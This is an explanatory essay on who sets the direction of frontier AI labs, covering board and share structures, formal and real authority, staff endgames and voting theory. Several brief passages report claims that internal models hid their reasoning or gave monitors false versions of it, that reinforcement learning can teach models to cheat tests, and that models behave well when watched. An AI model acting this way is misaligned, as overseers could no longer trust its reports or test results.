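# Who sets the direction of a frontier AI lab: founders, boards and staff with different aims

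## What is a lab's direction, and who could set it?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Each new model takes so much money and computing power that a lab can pursue only a few directions at once, and the people inside it often disagree about which ones. Founders, directors, investors and researchers can all want the lab to succeed and still want different things from its technology.

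Suppose a lab finishes a model far stronger than anything it sells. Some staff want to release it with safeguards, others want to keep it for the lab's own researchers, and a few think the lab should stop training new models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees at the two companies were having much the same argument in November 2026. The lab cannot follow all of this advice. Delaying the decision is also a choice, because the model stays internal in the meantime.

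A lab's direction is the pattern in its large choices about what to train, release, sell, refuse and lobby for. Deciding what to train includes deciding when to start the next training run and whether to start it at all. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, for one recent model so that it could improve security. A lab also decides what to release and in what form, and whom to serve, such as the public, businesses, scientists or armed forces. It also decides how much to spend on safety, which takes time as well as money. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases.

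The last kind of decision is what to ask of lawmakers. It matters because a lab can refuse to slow down alone while supporting a rule that would slow everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's position this way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-listing documents.

A lab has a direction as a company, and the people in it have their own endgames. An endgame is the final outcome a person wants from advanced AI and the route they think leads there. People with different endgames sometimes want the same decision, then disagree about the next one. One researcher may oppose a release because she thinks nobody can control the model and wants every lab to stop. A colleague may oppose it because he wants the company to use the model to build a better one first.

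Six companies stand out among the frontier labs, and they began in quite different ways:

- OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Sam Altman is its chief executive.
- Anthropic dates from 2021, when seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded it. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.
- Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, merged it with the Google Brain research team in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge.
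- Meta trains its models inside a company that lives on advertising. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded it as Facebook in 2004 and is its chief executive.
- xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is the creation of Elon Musk, who founded it in 2023, eight years after he helped to found OpenAI.
- DeepSeek is Chinese. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that he had also co-founded.

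### Boards, votes and legal forms

A board of directors is the small group at the top of a company's legal structure. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, oversees the other officers and sets broad policy, but it does not usually run the company day to day. Most American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, and the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business under the management or direction of its board. Shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and vote on a few fundamental changes such as mergers or charter amendments. *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a chapter on corporate law, describes the arrangement as a triangle with the shareholders at its base.

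A shareholder who dislikes a release cannot order the company to withdraw it. Directors owe the company and its shareholders loyalty and care. But according to Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, business decisions generally belong to the board, and the law defers to directors who meet those duties. The shareholder's main remedy is to elect different directors. Whoever controls more than half the votes can normally choose the whole board.

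A supervoting share carries more votes than its economic stake would give it. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, with a tenth of the economic stake. Technology founders like this arrangement. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic has an extreme version, a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits.

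A company's legal form also affects what its directors may do with their power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in its charter, under the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, states that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". When its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic was on course to be the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

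The word "balance" gives directors a lot of discretion. The statute assigns no weights to the three interests, and it gives members of the public no claim on a director merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. That leaves enforcement to shareholders, whose own profit is one of the interests being balanced. Critics raised this problem with OpenAI's first restructuring plan in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

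OpenAI has a more unusual structure, a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, which has no owners. The original non-profit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and in October 2025 that subsidiary became the public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27% but appoints no directors. The Foundation's control therefore comes from special voting rights and has little to do with the size of its shareholding.

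A charity's directors must serve its purpose, and state attorneys general can intervene if they do not. How much protection this gives depends heavily on who the directors are. In October 2026, by the count of the critical website *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so most of the people supervising that board were also members of it.

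### Who holds which lever

Founders may hold shares with extra votes, and they often know the technology well and have the loyalty of the staff. The chief executive, who may also be a founder, hires the managers, runs the company between board meetings and has a lot of influence over what the board hears. Directors can replace the chief executive. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors.

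Investors hold votes in most companies, but they may have more influence through what the company needs from them. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. Both also sell Anthropic the computing power it depends on. Staff have the least formal power of anyone inside the company, but they know the models most closely. They can object, decline a task or leave.

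Governments can pass laws, award or withhold contracts, sue, and bargain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count, before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance profit against its mission, but one concession requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain regretted that this rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying, so the directors can still weigh profit when they decide what to ask of lawmakers.

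### Formal and real authority

Some of these levers are legal rights and some are not. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, they argue, but if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly similar things, she will approve the proposal because she might otherwise pick something worse. The subordinate has then in effect decided. They see this pattern throughout companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

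OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, has strong formal authority. It belongs to the Foundation's board and can demand changes to a model or halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. But OpenAI's staff build and test the models. If the committee knows a model only through a staff report, it has little basis for rejecting what the staff recommend.

Aghion and Tirole put the point in a short formula. Let E be the chance that the superior learns enough to judge the options herself, and e the chance that the subordinate does. Let B be her gain from the option she would like best, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she expects to gain

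E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

In an invented example, the committee's E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6. The committee makes its own choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9) it approves what the staff want, and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough and nothing goes ahead. Its expected gain is about 0.63B. If the committee works harder and E rises to 0.4, the gain rises to about 0.72B as long as e stays at 0.9. But in the model the staff then work less hard, because a subordinate who expects a superior to overrule him has less reason to look for good options. If e falls below about 0.64, the committee is worse off than it was when E was 0.2.

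Aghion and Tirole's trade-off applies when nobody knows at the start which option is best. They distinguish this from ordinary monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct and more monitoring simply improves behaviour. The trade-off is therefore not an argument against safety checks in general. A board faces it when second-guessing a research plan, but not when checking whether staff ran a required test.

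Two further results bear on labs. The first is that when interests diverge enough, a subordinate does better by keeping information to himself, since a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A board may therefore hear least from managers when it most needs their information. The second is that if some options would do the superior real harm, and the subordinate holds evidence that she can verify, she can withhold approval until she sees evidence that rules those options out. A safety committee could use its veto this way without understanding the model as well as the staff do, but it would need evidence it can check and people to check it. The 2025 agreement gives the Foundation access to the company's research, models and employees, though Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee could be effective without ample resources.

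Overload and urgency also shift real authority downwards, because directors with many decisions and little time cannot investigate each one. The difficulty of reversing a decision has the same effect. A chief executive usually acts without asking the board first, and if stepping in afterwards would be very disruptive, the board will do so only when it expects a large loss from leaving things alone. A power that a board almost never uses may therefore still be real, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is.

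Knowledge is only one source of real authority. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, adds control over capital and computing power, and doubts that giving formal rights to public-spirited outsiders does much to counter that control. Such directors may have fewer conflicts of interest than founders or investors, but they tend to know less than the founders and may give way to investors if the company would otherwise fail. The argument is persuasive for a start-up that is short of cash, but less so for a rich lab. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October 2026 filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so any single investor's threat to withhold money would carry less weight. However, it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times as much.

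## What different outcomes do people inside the labs want?

People who work at frontier labs want at least seven different outcomes, and one person can want several of them. A researcher may hope that AI will cure diseases, want the United States to build it before China does, and look forward to selling her shares. She can pursue all of these until the lab faces a decision that helps one and harms another, as releasing a powerful new model often does.

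### Seven endgames and what each implies for a release

Anthropic's leaders publicly argue for an outcome in which the most careful developer leads the field and its practices become the standard for everyone else. Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, in which he restates the case. Amodei argues that a company that builds the technology responsibly shows that others could do the same, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. His examples of choices that required sacrifice include strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model and support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. Pursuing this outcome means releasing strong models with heavy safeguards and published test results. Releases can be delayed, but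 not for so long that a less careful rival takes the lead.

Some of the staff in Mills's report want development to slow or stop until researchers have better ways to control models. They worry that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, can also teach it to cheat when cheating scores well. They also worry about claims from unnamed sources that some of the strongest internal models have hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a false version of it. These staff care more about the decision to train a model than the decision to release it, and they see withholding a finished model as only a partial success. The lab can still use that model to build a stronger one, and unreleased models can also do damage, as they did in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

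Other people want to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as soon as possible. If it would cure diseases and end poverty, every year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Altman and Amodei both justify their companies' spending by the prospect of medical breakthroughs, faster science and less inequality, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Someone with this goal may value a public release mainly because sales pay for computing power. But if the lab's own researchers could use the model to build its successor sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement, giving them the computing power that customers would otherwise use might serve the goal better.

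Others want labs to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can run, study and change it. They think no handful of companies should own such powerful technology. DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models. A lab cannot recall published weights, and users can strip out the safeguards. People who favour openness accept this because they think concentrated power is the greater danger, or because they expect outsiders to find faults that the lab would miss. They would dislike one solution Mills describes, in which the top companies keep the strongest models to themselves and sell products for business, science and mathematics. This might prevent accidents, but it would leave a few firms with abilities that nobody else had.

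People who want a national lead think advanced AI will decide which countries are powerful, and that their own country would use it better than its rivals. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that American lab executives make this case about China. This view implies serving one's own government early and keeping models away from companies in rival countries. Amodei cites Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China and its support for export controls. Even releasing a model at home carries a risk, because foreign developers can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) counts distillation among the ways Anthropic has sped up the race.

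Scientists may simply want to understand intelligence or use AI to solve problems in other fields. For that they need the best model, enough computing power and permission to publish, but they don't need the model to be public. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude that the company had not released. Scientists inside the lab could be content with keeping such a model private, though university scientists would have reason to object.

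The last endgame is to build a very valuable company. People who want this can argue that customers pay for what they find useful, and that profits fund the research everyone else at the lab wants to do. Staff who own shares also have a lot of money at stake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by late November. This endgame favours selling a model as soon as the expected revenue exceeds the expected cost of accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. It supports safety work that protects the company but gives little reason to prevent harms the company would never have to pay for.

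### Disagreements about values and about facts

Two colleagues can disagree about a release because they want different things or because they expect different things to happen. Evidence can change their expectations, but it cannot determine how they should weigh getting cures a year earlier against a small chance of human extinction.

Suppose two colleagues agree that superintelligence would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that delaying it by a year would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 8 million lives on average (0.001 × 8 billion), but 20 million people would die whom superintelligence would have saved. A colleague who counts only people alive today would go ahead, while one who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent might well wait. No experiment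 would resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

Now suppose new research convinces them both that a year's delay would lower the risk by one percentage point. The delay would then save 80 million lives on average, and both would choose to wait, even though their values still differ. A lab can therefore settle some disputes without its staff agreeing on what matters most.

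Some staff will think it wrong for a lab to impose a risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it, even if the expected benefits are larger. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you could do it more safely than a competitor. He has no confident answer, but he thinks that anyone who takes on the task must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

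Much of the reported argument inside the labs is about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Cloaking Inequity's *AI Code Red* (2026). So8res quotes Amodei as saying in a September interview that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". It is hard to tell how far apart the two men are, because Amodei did not give a number there, some people would call 10% not all that high, and the two may mean different things by going wrong.

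People also disagree about whether present methods can solve the problem of controlling the strongest models. Some of Mills's sources think it is fixable, while others are not convinced. Mowshowitz thinks that opinions of Anthropic depend heavily on this. He argues that Anthropic is a good company to have at the front if the problems are hard but a careful, well-run company could solve them. If they are much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim whoever leads.

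More testing should in principle narrow this disagreement, but reasonable people can still read the same clean test report differently. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned in September 2026 that models increasingly recognise when somebody is watching them, The New Voice of Ukraine reports. A model that behaves well only during tests would produce good results, so a good result should reassure people less than it once did, though a bad result is still informative.

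### Would rivals stop, and does staying ahead speed the race?

The case for a careful leader depends on what rivals would do if the careful lab held back. If they would carry on regardless, holding back only gives them the lead. Calvin's list of complaints includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The case is much weaker if the rivals would stop too, or if the careful lab's own progress drives them.

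Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He left about three months before he published the letter in November 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He believes that the founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people, but he sees this as part of the problem. People who think their lab will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and they can justify compromising on safety as necessary to do so.

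He sees this in how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. It also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, under which it does not store business customers' data. He blames competitive pressure for both changes.

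A simple inequality helps to show what is at issue. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if a careless lab leads and c the chance if a careful lab leads. Let g be the amount by which the careful lab's taking part raises the chance that a careful lab leads, and let s be the extra risk that comes from a faster race. Taking part lowers the total risk if

g × (r − c) > s.

Suppose r is 20%, c is 10% and g is 0.4, so the left side is 4 percentage points. The lab should take part if its presence speeds up the race enough to add 2 points of risk, but not if it adds 6. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Amodei would add to the left side, because he expects a careful leader to improve its rivals' behaviour.

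Zarkesh thinks that s is large. In his account, Anthropic advanced the frontier, helped Chinese developers through distillation, and pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. His argument depends on how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic, but he does not estimate this. OpenAI and Google had strong reasons of their own to move quickly.

Zarkesh's more original point about r is that the worse Anthropic's staff think their rivals are, the easier it is to justify their own work, which gives them an incentive to keep thinking badly of those rivals. He found it deeply unsettling that work he was proud of might have done harm, and he says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. He had once likened the company's culture to a hive mind, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). The incentive makes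 the staff's shared opinion of OpenAI weaker evidence than it would be if they had no stake in it, though they may still be right, and Zarkesh accepts that their distrust has historical reasons. The same caution applies to people who have left, since they may want to believe they were right to go.

Late in 2026, both sides got some evidence about whether rivals would slow down together. OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts unseen text, and its chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on development, which Altman endorsed. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no promise that others would publish theirs. He concedes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on this measure to favor it, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do.

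Anthropic has made concessions too. Zarkesh credits it with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pre-training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These steps suggest that Anthropic was sometimes willing to risk its lead, which is consistent with his claim that the bar for such decisions was very high. None of this shows that the labs would keep to an agreement, but each step gives other labs something to check and makes it a little harder to assume that nobody else would ever slow down.

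### How many people hold each view?

Anthropic's growth has made it harder to generalize about what its staff want. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. Zarkesh joined more than three years after its founding and still calls himself an early employee, which suggests that most of his colleagues arrived even later.

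According to Nolan, Anthropic has at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. She cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, all unnamed. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Nolan's claim is plausible, since a company that hires thousands of people to sell and run its products will attract some who care mainly about the products. But newcomers also include people whose main concern is risk. Joe Carlsmith had led research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on the stakes of very powerful AI, including whether it would come soon and turn out badly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move to a job helping to design Claude's character.

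Opinion outside the company has also shifted. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His own view is on the record, but he does not name the researchers or say how many there are.

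Mills has over two dozen sources, more than Nolan, and they are also unnamed. Several employees told her that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers said they feared that executives would put profits first. So many sources make it very likely that the debate is real, but they don't show how many staff are on each side. Two dozen people would be about half a percent of Anthropic's workforce even if all of them worked there, and Mills also spoke to people at OpenAI and outside both companies. Worried staff may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones, but others will have kept quiet to protect their jobs, so the share of staff who are worried could be higher or lower than the coverage suggests.

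Anthropic polled its staff in August 2026 and compared their answers with those of American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who answered expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI could take over at least 80% of their present job by then, compared with only 5% of American workers. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do, and drew much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. They therefore seem to differ mainly in how fast they expect AI to improve.

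박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that 1,334 staff from all departments answered between 9 and 12 August. That is roughly a quarter of the workforce, based on November's headcount. But Anthropic ran the poll itself and did not weight the answers to match its whole staff, so departments that replied more often count for more. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". The public could, and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded those "don't know" answers. These differences can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 91% and 39%, though its exact size is uncertain.

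The survey measured what staff expect, which is weak evidence of what they want. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 might want to slow down because there is little time to prepare, or speed up because the benefits are close. To find out how many staff favor each endgame, researchers would have to ask them what they would do with a particular model, and then whether they would change their minds if rivals agreed to stop or if the risk turned out to be ten times lower. The follow-up questions would help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

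## How can an organisation whose members disagree have a goal?

In 1934 and 1935 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on how organisations make decisions, studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee. The school board and the city's public works department ran them together and kept disagreeing about how to divide spending between upkeep and supervising play, though *Decision making in Economics* (2020) recounts that they were not competing for territory. Under economic theory, they should have moved money between the two uses until the last dollar spent on each did equal good, but they had no way of making that comparison. People in this position fall back on sub-goals, things they can observe and act on, such as well-kept grounds. Which sub-goal they pick depends on their experience, their department and sometimes their own interests.

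Nobody can say how many weeks of its lead over a rival a frontier lab should give up for one more week of safety testing, so the security team works on security and the sales team on sales. The two teams can do their jobs well without agreeing on what the company is for.

### Goals as sets of requirements

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Simon argued that a decision rarely serves a single goal. It has to meet a set of requirements, which he called constraints, and he thought it made more sense to call the whole set the organisation's goal than any one requirement in it. Someone planning a cheap diet, for example, wants a low bill but also enough protein, calories and vitamins. She may well buy the same food whether she calls the low bill her goal and the vitamins a constraint, or the other way round.

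Suppose a lab will release a model only if it expects at least $2 billion a year in sales, the model does not help testers plan a biological weapon, and serving it takes no more than a third of the lab's chips. The head of sales may see the revenue as the goal, while the head of safety may see passing the weapons test as the goal. They can still approve the same release if it meets all three requirements.

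The differences between members matter more when they look for options. Simon pointed out that people use some requirements to come up with proposals and others only to check them. A sales team would start from what customers will pay for and then check whether it is safe, while a safety team would start from products it already trusts. People also tend to accept an option that is good enough instead of comparing every alternative and taking the best, which Simon called "satisficing" (Simonsen, 1994, *Herbert A. Simon*). Whoever drafts the proposals therefore has a lot of influence, even over colleagues who apply the same checks.

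Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, stress that the requirements in Simon's idea are separate, so doing very well on one does not make up for failing another. In the example, $10 billion in expected sales would not excuse a failed weapons test. Managers under pressure may be tempted to excuse the failure anyway, so the rule depends on their willingness to keep to it.

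The requirements come from the people an organisation depends on. According to Simonsen's summary of Simon's earlier book *Administrative Behavior* (1947), customers contribute because they value what the organisation does, owners get profit, prestige and power, and employees accept its decisions in return for wages and other rewards that generally have little to do with its objective. This description of employees fits a frontier lab poorly. Many of Anthropic's early staff joined because they wanted AI to go well, which makes them more like Simon's customers, a group that includes volunteers and anyone else who personally values the objective. A higher salary may not compensate them for a change of direction.

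Simon's account explains how people with different motives can agree on a decision. It is less helpful when no option meets every requirement, for example when the only model that would earn enough also fails the weapons test. Somebody then has to give up a requirement, and the list of requirements does not determine who.

### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) starts from the premise that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons, 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*). They described the firm as a coalition of groups whose cooperation it needs, each with its own demands. A lab's coalition would include researchers, salespeople, investors and the companies that supply its computing power. These groups bargain over what the firm will do, reach partial agreements that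 may contradict one another, and reopen them when circumstances change. They called this the quasi-resolution of conflict.

Members of an organisation bargain by offering what Cyert and March called side payments, which can be money, authority, better treatment or a promise about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The promise determines what kind of school it will be as well as who benefits. Anthropic's former commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions worked partly like this, whatever else its leaders meant by it, because it gave cautious researchers a reason to work there. But people inside an organisation often cannot write such promises into a contract, so when Anthropic dropped the commitment, a researcher who had joined because of it could object or leave but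 could hardly sue.

Firms also give different goals to different departments. Labs have separate safety and product teams, so their staff can start work without first settling the company's priorities. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organisations, describes two Motorola units with rival technologies that fought over money and customers. After the company separated them, each concentrated on its own technology, and the fight turned into more useful competition.

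Separation works less well when departments share resources or work. A lab's safety and product teams need the same chips and work on the same model, so their conflict returns when the lab has to set a release date. Each team also has a reason to slant its reports. Cyert and March expected teams to do this and managers to adjust for it. But a chief executive who assumes that the safety team always exaggerates will also discount its honest warnings.

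Staff who disagree about how safe a model should be may still agree on a level that is safe enough, and then they need not argue further about a model that meets it. Labs' published risk thresholds set such levels. *Structuring the situation* (2023) explains that managers judge what is good enough by comparing results with past performance and with other firms, and look for changes only when results fall short. It counts well over 200 studies of this behaviour, most of them about profit, though some find that accidents lead firms to improve safety. The comparison with other firms is worrying for AI, because a lab that bases its standard on the industry's will lower it if rivals lower theirs. Managers also tend to concentrate on whatever they measure and lose sight of the broader goal.

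Organisations can also deal with goals one after another. A lab might spend the spring on a launch and the summer on security, so that nobody has to say which matters more. Managers work on the goal with the most pressing shortfall and move on once they have met the target. Anthropic's decision to delay one model's pre-training while it improved security fits this pattern. According to *Content and process*, taking goals in turn saves effort and reduces conflict but can lead to worse decisions. The order matters a great deal when a step, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be reversed.

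A company with low profits may still give priority to safety. *Content and process* describes a study by Gaba and Greve (2019) of how airlines change their fleets. Replacing a type of aircraft that has a poor safety record is expensive, so safety and profit conflict, at least in the short term. Yet airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low. Gaba and Greve argue that managers who fear for their company give priority to whichever goal they think its survival depends on, and a crash could ruin a weak airline. A struggling lab would behave the same way only if its managers thought an accident would ruin it. If they expected to run out of money first, or expected other people to bear most of the harm, low profits could make them less careful.

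Plenty of money makes these conflicts easier to live with. Cyert and March used the word "slack" for resources beyond what a firm needs to keep its coalition together. *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) quotes their remark that slack leads to "a muting of problems of scarcity". A lab with slack can pay for safety research as well as a new product. But a rich lab can still be short of chips, and its teams may compete hard for computing power.

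Even staff who agreed about everything would need some of these devices. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated organisations whose members had no conflicts of interest but had to improve several weakly related measures at once. The members got stuck because they could not find changes that helped on every measure, and the problem was worse when their tasks depended on one another. Performance recovered when members followed a single goal, when departments had different goals, or when the goal changed over time. Obloj and Sengul (2020), also described in *Content and process*, found that real firms with more goals were less likely to improve on any given one, except revenue and profit margins. A lab's incomplete and shifting priorities may therefore be partly a way of getting things done, and are not by themselves proof of bad faith.

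### A majority vote with no stable winner

A decision about one finished model is hard to split up or postpone. Suppose a lab lets its staff choose between releasing the model, keeping it for internal use and halting work on it. The options come from the real dispute over unreleased models, but the shares below are invented.

| Group | Share of staff | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
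|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial staff | 40% | Release | Internal use | Halt |
| Staff who want to lead but not release | 35% | Internal use | Halt | Release |
| Staff who want a pause and fear secret use most | 25% | Halt | Release | Internal use |

Release beats internal use by 65 to 35, because the staff who want a pause would rather have the model in public than in secret. Internal use beats halting by 75 to 25, and halting beats release by 60 to 40. So whatever the lab chooses, a majority would prefer something else, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

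An executive could therefore truthfully tell the board that 65% of staff would rather release the model than keep it secret. Protesters could just as truthfully write in a letter that 60% of staff would rather halt than release it.

If the lab holds two votes, with the winner of the first going on to face the remaining option, the order determines the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
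|---|---|---|---|
| Release or internal use | Release, 65 to 35 | Release or halt | Halt, 60 to 40 |
| Internal use or halt | Internal use, 75 to 25 | Internal use or release | Release, 65 to 35 |
| Halt or release | Halt, 60 to 40 | Halt or internal use | Internal use, 75 to 25 |

Whoever sets the order can get any of the three results by holding back the option she wants until the second vote.

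Tactical voting does not remove this power. Suppose the first vote is between release and internal use. Commercial staff can see that release would then lose to a halt, so they do better to back internal use, which would win. If everyone looks ahead like this, the order that used to produce a halt produces internal use, the one that used to produce release produces a halt, and the one that used to produce internal use produces release. The person setting the order can still get any of the three outcomes, provided she knows the voters are looking ahead.

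The same arithmetic applies to a board or committee split in these proportions. A chair who never votes could influence the result more than any voting member. If the group keeps arguing, the result is internal use by default.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that changing the voting rule cannot solve the whole problem. His theorem is about rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. He set out a few conditions that a reasonable rule might meet:

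- It produces a consistent group ranking, with no circles, whatever rankings the members hold.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single member gets her way on every pair of options regardless of what everyone else wants.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all these conditions. Majority voting fails the consistency condition, as the example shows. A points system avoids the circle, but removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose an option gets two points from each person who ranks it first and one from each who ranks it second. For every 100 staff, internal use scores 110, release 105 and halting 85, so internal use wins. But if somebody takes halting off the ballot, release beats internal use by 65 to 35. A manager who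 wanted release could get it by ruling out halting, the least popular option.

Arrow's theorem does not prove that a group cannot decide, or that votes usually go in circles. If the staff who want a pause had feared release more than secret internal use, internal use would have beaten both alternatives. The theorem also does not prove that a lab needs a dictator. A leader with a settled view can end a deadlock, but so can a rule that keeps the status quo unless two thirds of the members want to change it. Arrow's dictator has far more power than a casting vote gives, because the dictator would win every comparison even if all the other members disagreed.

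The theorem also covers only rankings, which leave out how much people care. Two colleagues may both prefer a halt to a release, one only slightly and the other because he thinks the release could kill millions. Bargaining can take account of that difference, so side payments can sometimes settle a dispute that voting cannot.

### The cost of deciding together

Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that disagreement helps to explain who owns companies. Investors, workers, customers or suppliers could each own a firm, and he expected ownership to go to whichever group made the combined costs of owning the firm and dealing with non-owners lowest. Those costs include making decisions together, which gets harder as the owners' interests diverge. Meetings take longer, factions form, and a majority can impose losses on a minority that exceed its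 own gains. If 60 workers vote for a plan that gives each of them $1,000 and costs each of the other 40 workers $3,000, the plan passes and the group is $60,000 worse off.

Investors can agree on a goal more easily than workers, because most investors want their shares to be worth more, while workers differ in their skills, pay and plans for the future. Hansmann used this difference to explain why staff-owned firms are most common where the members do similar work, as in law partnerships.

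Researchers at a frontier lab can do the same work for the same pay and still want opposite things from AI. Hansmann was writing mainly about economic interests, but a disagreement about human extinction is unlikely to be easier to settle than an economic one. By his logic, a staff-controlled lab would need to recruit like-minded people or accept a lot of argument. But like-mindedness can hide mistakes, as Zarkesh's regrets about Anthropic suggest.

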